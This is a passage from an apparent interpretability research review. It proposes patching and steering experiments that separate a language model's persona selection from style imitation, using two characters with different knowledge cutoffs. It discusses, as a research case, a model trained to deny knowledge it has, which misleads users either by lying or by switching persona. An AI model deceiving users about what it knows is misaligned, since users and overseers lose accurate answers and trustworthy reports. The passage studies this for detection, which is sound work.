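Sun and colleagues propose a surface-invariance test for future work. Raters would see the same character in several styles, alongside decoys matched for length. For example, the nurse might write a text message, a long letter to her sister and a formal incident report. Each decoy would be another character's text of the same length and format. Raters should recognise the nurse in all three styles, but their judgments of the decoys should vary. If an intervention replaced the nurse with the programmer, the raters' answer should then change in all three styles.

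The test's reasoning matches the definition of a persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which allows someone to write formally at work and casually with friends but requires their values to stay the same. An intervention that affected only the text message would have changed only the character's style.

The proposal also requires the intervention to change at least two behaviours together, and these behaviours must share no wording, format or other surface cue. The persona prompt must not dictate them. For this reason, *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), which tests whether personality carries over from one story to another, avoids role names and orders such as "always read before talking". It uses the same description of about 80 words in every story.

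One suitable behaviour is a limit on what the character knows. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which the model can read something its character can't perceive. In one, a character who knows no Spanish overhears that a mirror is in the warehouse. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, and the measure is

$$D = I(\text{reply uses its own scene's fact}) - I(\text{reply uses the twin's fact})$$

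where $I$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Guesses cancel out on average because they are as likely to match one twin as the other. If every reply revealed the hidden fact, the average would be 100 percentage points. In 11 open-weight models it was 66.7 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72.2 for speech marked as inaudible, although most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive. A model can therefore speak in a character's voice while using knowledge the character lacks.

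Researchers could use this measure in a patching experiment by copying the model's internal state from a run where the character speaks Spanish into one where the character doesn't. If the patch changed what the character knows, $D$ should rise. The experiment would need an open model that normally doesn't leak the secret. Gemma-4-31B may qualify, since it leaked only 3.1 points when the scene directly marked the speech as not understood. Researchers should also vary the format, because changing only the layout of the scene description raised the same model's score for unheard speech from 0 to 62 points.

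*CHARM* (2026) adds a useful control for historical characters. It asks whether the character has heard of something modern, and separately asks a factual question about it without mentioning the limit on the character's knowledge. It also puts a third question to a character who would know the answer, to check that the model has the fact. Without this check, a character could appear ignorant only because the model lacks the fact.

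Choices could also show whether an intervention changes the character or only its style. *ANIMASK* compared the actions of models playing story characters with and without a persona description. The actions differed at roughly one decision in four. At those points, the description determined the action 54% to 68% of the time in five models and 36% in Gemini. These figures exclude characters whose persona failed an initial check, so they probably overstate the typical effect. The study changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what inside the model produced the decisions.

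In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) intervened directly on Gemma-3-27B's choices. They offered the model pairs of tasks, recorded which it chose to complete, and trained a linear probe to predict its preferences from its activations. They then added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the other's. The model chose a task about 1% of the time under the strongest push against it and about 99% of the time under the strongest push towards it. A random direction had no effect.

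The probe was trained only on the default assistant, but its direction also controlled choices under six persona prompts, with an average swing from about 5% to 95%. Replies that fulfilled harmful requests scored lower than harmless replies on the same topics under the assistant, but higher under an evil persona. Scores from a second probe, trained on a separate model's encoding of the same conversations, shifted the same way but didn't reverse, so the words of the conversation alone seem unlikely to explain the reversal.

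Of the experiments on personas, Gilg and colleagues' is the hardest to reconcile with pure style imitation, because choosing between two tasks doesn't require a particular style. But they made each persona choose a particular task and didn't turn one persona into another. The same kind of steering also didn't produce a similar swing in Qwen-3.5-122B, so the result may not hold for larger models or other designs.

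Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing a model's choices. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), steering with vectors built from a model's own choices had 13.5 times as much effect on its behaviour as on its self-reports, measured in log odds. Vectors built from risk dispositions or Big Five profiles changed how the models described themselves but barely changed what they did, with a ratio of only 0.06. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that, even without steering, some links seen in people, such as the one between agreeableness and sycophancy, were weak or absent in models.

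### Where models separate values and political views

Values and political opinions seem closer to character than tone is, so finding where a network represents them might help separate character from style. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) had three models read statements associated with 14 personas, including conservatives, utilitarians and extraverts. For each persona, they compared the models' activations on statements that fitted it with those on statements that didn't. The activations differed most in the final third of the layers. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the five ethical theories shared 17.6% of the activation vector's entries, while the four political views shared 9.4%. Each political view also had more entries of its own (2.1% to 5.5%) than each ethical theory did (0.4% to 1.4%).

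These results are correlational because Cintas and colleagues did not edit any activations. The models read the statements but didn't speak as the personas. Vocabulary may account for much of the separation. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, the personality statements already scored 0.50 to 0.64 in layer 1, where the activations still mostly reflect individual words, and about 0.8 in the last layer.

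Other studies of political views did intervene. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most informative attention head in Llama-3.1-8B was in layer 30 of 32. Steering 256 heads moved the model's answers on a political questionnaire towards the target ideology for all 11 wordings of the English prompt. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) got the best results from steering intermediate layers.

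In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) explains why the best layer for reading a political view needn't be the best for changing it. Tam trained probes, also in Llama 3.1 8B, on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probes were most accurate at the deepest layer, but a change there would feed directly into the next word, with no later layers to act on it. Tam therefore steered at layer 18.

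At the same strength, steering along this direction sometimes changed the model's position and sometimes only its style. When the model completed a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15, it wrote about benefits for workers when steered left and costs for families when steered right. When it completed a sentence about repealing Obamacare, it argued against repeal whether steered left or right, quoting a Democratic politician in one version and citing medical associations in the other. Testing only one of these sentences would therefore mislead researchers about whether the direction controls opinion or style.

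## A two-persona experiment that would separate the accounts

In an appendix to their post on persona selection, Marks and colleagues describe a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. A developer trains the network to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who knows the results and lies. It could also learn to simulate Alice on most questions and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Both mechanisms would produce the same answer and mislead the user, but in the second no character would be lying, because Bob really doesn't know.

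A transcript can't show which of these happened, but interventions could. The protocol proposed below adapts the example to personas set by the context. Nobody seems to have run all of it, but researchers studying how models track characters in a text have run several parts.

### The prompts

Each prompt describes both characters and then gives a cue naming the speaker, as in "Alice is a nurse who knows events up to 2025. Bob is a programmer who knows events up to 2020. Bob speaks next." The speaker then says a few sentences about the weather, worded identically in every version, and answers a multiple-choice question. The weather passage gives the model somewhere to store persona information after the cue, without adding words typical of either character.

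The main question is who won the most recent Olympic men's 100 metres. Alice should choose Noah Lyles, who won in 2024, and Bob should choose Usain Bolt, who won in 2016. The options also include Marcell Jacobs, who won at the Games held in 2021. Asking about the most recent winner works better than asking who won in 2024, because Bob would answer the second question by saying he didn't know, and a model may have a general pathway for that reply. The model must have learned the 2024 result.

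For a second question, the experimenter describes a patient and asks how urgent the case is. A nurse and a programmer should often disagree about this, although the prompt doesn't specify an opinion for either.

| Version | Alice | Bob | Cue | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nurse, 2025 | Programmer, 2020 | Alice | Lyles |
| B | Nurse, 2025 | Programmer, 2020 | Bob | Bolt |
| C | Programmer, 2020 | Nurse, 2025 | Bob | Lyles |
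| D | Nurse, 2022 | Programmer, 2020 | Bob | Bolt |

Versions A and B differ only in the cue, and B and C only in the descriptions. Version D is for testing attention patterns. Each replacement word must have as many tokens as the original, and half of the prompts should introduce Bob first. The order matters because *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that a probe could decode the first character's traits from activations much later in a list than it could for most other characters.

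### Patching the cue and swapping the descriptions

The first intervention starts with version B and replaces the activation at "Bob" in the cue with the activation at "Alice" from version A. Recomputing everything after the cue would only check that the patch works, so the informative test leaves the cached entries for the weather passage unchanged and recomputes only the question. If the model attends to the cue again when processing the question, the answer should be Alice's. If it selected a speaker at the cue and stored that selection in later entries, the answer should still be Bob's.

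Researchers would need to repeat the patch at every layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that, in simple sentences, patching changes the output at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers. A late patch at the cue could therefore have no effect because the model has already copied the information elsewhere.

The second intervention replaces the cached keys and values of both descriptions in version B with those from version C. The text still says that Bob is a programmer, but the cache now describes him as a nurse who knows events up to 2025. If researchers make the swap before the model reads the cue, Bob should choose Lyles on any account in which a persona can affect content. If they make the swap after the weather passage and leave all later entries unchanged, the re-reading account still predicts Lyles, but Bob should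 choose Bolt if his character is already stored in those entries. The fixed passage serves the same purpose as the shared text in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, who left replacing keys and values separately to future work.

Bogdan and Lindsey's patching experiments come close to this swap. They gave Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool" and started a reply that had to name the tall character. Swapping the activations at two characters' descriptions changed which name the model gave. Each character's trait could also be read from the activations at the next character's tokens, but swapping those activations had no effect. For this kind of question, the model seems to take the trait from the original description, which favours the re-reading account. But the model was answering questions about characters, not speaking as one, and it had written very little before it answered.

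A swap can also fail because later activations change to match it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model marked each person, container and drink as first or second, and used these markers to find the answer. Swapping the markers at the people and containers changed the answer only when the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the markers at the drinks changed too, so all the markers still matched. In the persona experiment, a swap before the cue could fail to change the answer for the same reason, so researchers should run it with and without freezing later entries.

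### Separating where attention goes from what it retrieves

The third intervention copies attention patterns, without the values, from version A into version D. In version A, the relevant heads should attend to Alice's description. In version D, that description contains the year 2022, so attending to it should lead the model to answer Jacobs, which neither unpatched run produces. Copying the heads' whole outputs should instead produce Lyles. If the model still answers Bolt after both patches, those heads don't determine the speaker's knowledge.

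Prakash and colleagues obtained such an answer in one example where the original story led to "coffee" and the donor story to "tea". Patching the final token at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the original story. Patching after layer 56 produced "tea". The middle layers therefore held a pointer to the first or second drink, and the later layers held the drink itself.

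Patching patterns also produced a predicted third answer in the looped transformers that Wu and colleagues studied. In a related test on their language model, copying patterns from steered runs into unsteered ones gave the right answer in 248 of 256 cases. Copying only the values never gave the right answer, and neither did copying patterns from an unrelated problem. The persona experiment should include both controls.

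### Steering against different amounts of evidence

For the fourth intervention, researchers would remove the cue and give the model $N$ earlier answers that fit Bob, without naming the speaker. They would then steer from Alice towards Bob at several strengths $m$. If $L(m, N)$ is the log odds of Bolt against Lyles in a single prompt, the effect of steering is

$$D(m, N) = L(m, N) - L(0, N)$$

Under the belief-updating formula, $D = am$ for every value of $N$. With a threshold router, $D$ would instead stay near zero until the steering was strong enough, then jump suddenly. With more evidence for Bob, the jump would happen at a lower steering strength.

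The share of answers naming Jacobs also helps separate the accounts. A model that assigns probability to both Alice and Bob as the speaker should divide its answers between Lyles and Bolt. If the characters' knowledge limits lie along one direction, a position halfway between them might correspond to a person whose knowledge ends in 2022 and who would name Jacobs.

Steering only the weather passage and stopping before the question would test re-reading. If the answer still changed, the entries for the passage must affect it.

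Researchers could also patch individual heads at each value of $N$. In the pattern task that Wessel studied, the effect of the leading rule-carrying head in Gemma 2-2B grew about eightfold between one and ten examples, and the most important heads stayed largely the same. A similar result for personas would fit a gradual accumulation of evidence. A router would be a better fit if different heads became the most important near the crossover.

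### Giving Bob what Alice knows

The fifth intervention changes only Bob's knowledge. Researchers would first find the heads that respond when only the year in the speaker's description changes. They would then copy those heads' outputs from version A, where Alice speaks, into version B. If characters share components, the model should choose Lyles but still judge the patient's case as the programmer would. If each character has its own circuit, outputs from Alice's circuit should have little effect while Bob's is active.

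Prakash and colleagues ran a similar test on beliefs. They changed a sentence so that one character could see what the other was doing, then copied activations from the edited version into the original. Copying the sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink the other character had chosen. In layers 24 to 31, copying the activations of either that sentence or the question alone did nothing, but copying both worked. A patch at a single position can therefore fail even when one character's knowledge is transferable.

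A variant would apply the test to the original Olympics example. Researchers would use questions unrelated to sport to extract a signal that distinguishes Alice from Bob as the speaker, then measure it while the trained network denies knowing the result. If Alice is lying, the signal should still be Alice's. If the network has switched to Bob, the signal should be Bob's, and replacing it with Alice's should restore the correct answer. Training might have changed the signal, so researchers would have to check that it still distinguishes the two speakers on other questions.

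### Whether a "second speaker" signal transfers

The most specific test for routing is whether the model has a signal that selects the second character without carrying any of that character's traits. Researchers could estimate one from $n$ other pairs of characters:

$$v_{\text{second}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{second speaks}} - h_i^{\text{first speaks}}\right)$$

Each pair would appear in both orders, so that names, jobs and dates cancel out. The researchers would then add $v_{\text{second}}$ to version A, where Alice speaks and her description comes first. If the model then gave Bob's answers to both questions, $v_{\text{second}}$ must have selected him by his place in the text, because it contains nothing about programmers or 2020.

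Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, provide a template for this experiment. They gave LLaMA-30b sentences that place one person in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. They found that vectors they call binding IDs link each person to the right country. Swapping the two people's vectors reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 1%, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the countries' vectors as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

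The vectors also transferred between tasks. With three people in the text, accuracy was 88% with vectors from the same task, 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors, where chance is 33%. Vectors from a task with longer descriptions gave only 47%. Transfer may therefore be weaker in persona experiments, since descriptions of characters usually run to several words or sentences.

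The signal might also be relative, meaning "the other speaker" rather than "the second speaker". When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, Bogdan and Lindsey found separate representations for the current and previous characters, but none permanently reserved for the user or the assistant. Adding $v_{\text{second}}$ when Bob is already speaking would help distinguish these meanings, because a signal for the other speaker might switch the model back to Alice.

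### What each account predicts

The table gives predictions for the simplest version of each account. "Either" means the account is compatible with both a switch and no switch, usually because it doesn't specify where the model stores the persona.

| Intervention | Belief updating | Shared space | Re-reading | Routing | Style imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the cue, keep later entries | Either | Either | Alice answers | Bob answers | No change |
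| Swap descriptions before the cue | Lyles | Lyles | Lyles | Lyles | No change |
| Swap descriptions after the passage | Either | Either | Lyles | Bolt if the router has loaded Bob's character, Lyles if it only points to his description | No change |
| Patch attention patterns only | Either | Either | Jacobs | Jacobs if the router works through attention, otherwise Bolt | No change |
| Steer towards Bob while varying the evidence | Same shift in log odds at every $N$ | Smooth change, perhaps through Jacobs | No effect if steering stops before the question | A jump in each prompt | Wording changes, answers don't |
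| Insert Alice's knowledge while Bob speaks | Lyles, with triage slightly closer to Alice's | Lyles, with Bob's triage | Lyles, with Bob's triage | No change if circuits are separate | No change |
| Add the "second speaker" signal while Alice speaks | Either | Alice still answers | Bob answers if attention finds descriptions by order | Bob answers both questions | No change |

Style imitation predicts that versions A and B should lead to the same letters, which is a problem for it even before any intervention. A defender could reply that "2020" simply makes "Bolt" more likely. The triage question is harder to explain this way, although "nurse" could still be directly associated with some of the answers.

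### Gate heads as a template

Recent work on introspection shows how to test for a router made of two parts. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to the activation at one of ten positions in a prompt, then asked three models to name the position or answer "none". In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influenced whether a model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select which one.

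The best evidence for this division comes from a crossed patch. The researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with the vector at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still supplied a position. The division isn't complete, since both sets of heads affected how often the models reported anything. The study used the concepts the models had located most accurately in earlier trials, so the effects may be weaker for other concepts.

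For personas, gate heads might determine whether the model leaves the default assistant, and router heads might determine which character it plays. The two features that Danilov and colleagues found active across nearly all their personas would be candidates for the gate role. Researchers could take a run in which the default assistant answers, then insert gate outputs from version A and router outputs from version B. If the heads have these separate roles, Bob should answer, and swapping the two sources should make Alice answer. If the source of the gate outputs determined who answered instead, this separation of roles would not apply to personas.

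Most of the controls carry over to the persona experiment, which would need random vectors (these left accuracy below chance in the introspection task), random sets of heads from the same layers, and new characters and questions. Zou and colleagues also shuffled the answer labels to check that the models weren't relying on a fixed link between positions and labels. Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on 70% of prompts when the digits were in order, but on only 13% when they were shuffled. Another control put the relevant words in the prompt without intervention, to test whether their presence was enough. In the persona experiment, the weather passage could mention Alice without making her the speaker.

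### Results that would remain ambiguous

A successful transfer of the "second speaker" signal would show that the model can select a character separately from representing its traits. It would not show that the selector has an aim of its own, as in the engagement example, or that it activates separate circuits. The signal might only direct attention to one of the descriptions, in which case the routing and re-reading accounts would both be partly right. If the signal transfers, swapping the descriptions after the passage would help test this. If the swap changes the answer, the selector is probably a pointer to a description. If it doesn't, the model had probably already loaded the character.

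A failed transfer would be less informative. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two ways a model can retrieve information about an entity without using the entity's place in the order. The model can search for the group that contains the name in the question, or it can use a pointer to one particular word, which fails in any text without that word. A model that selected Bob in either way could have a real selection mechanism and still ignore a signal from other pairs.

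Training may also determine how general the selection signal is. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to link entities with attributes. Swapping the binding markers changed 100% of answers when any word could play either role during training, but only 44% when each word always had the same role. Chat models are trained on many conversations in which one speaker is the assistant, so their selection signal might work for that speaker but transfer poorly to Alice and Bob.

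The belief-updating and shared-space accounts would be difficult to separate, because a position along a direction can encode a degree of belief. If the model answered "Jacobs" during steering, that would favour the shared-space account, but only if the list of characters, fixed in advance, included nobody whose knowledge ends in 2022.

The model might also treat the task as reading comprehension. The default assistant could work out what Bob would say and choose that letter without Bob's persona governing anything else. All the studies of characters in this section asked models about people in a text, so their results may describe this ability rather than persona switching. Researchers could check by extracting a persona vector from prompts that describe Bob alone and testing whether it affects the triage answers in the two-character prompts. If it didn't, a clean result on the Olympics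 question would show how the model looks up facts about Bob, but not necessarily how it speaks as him.
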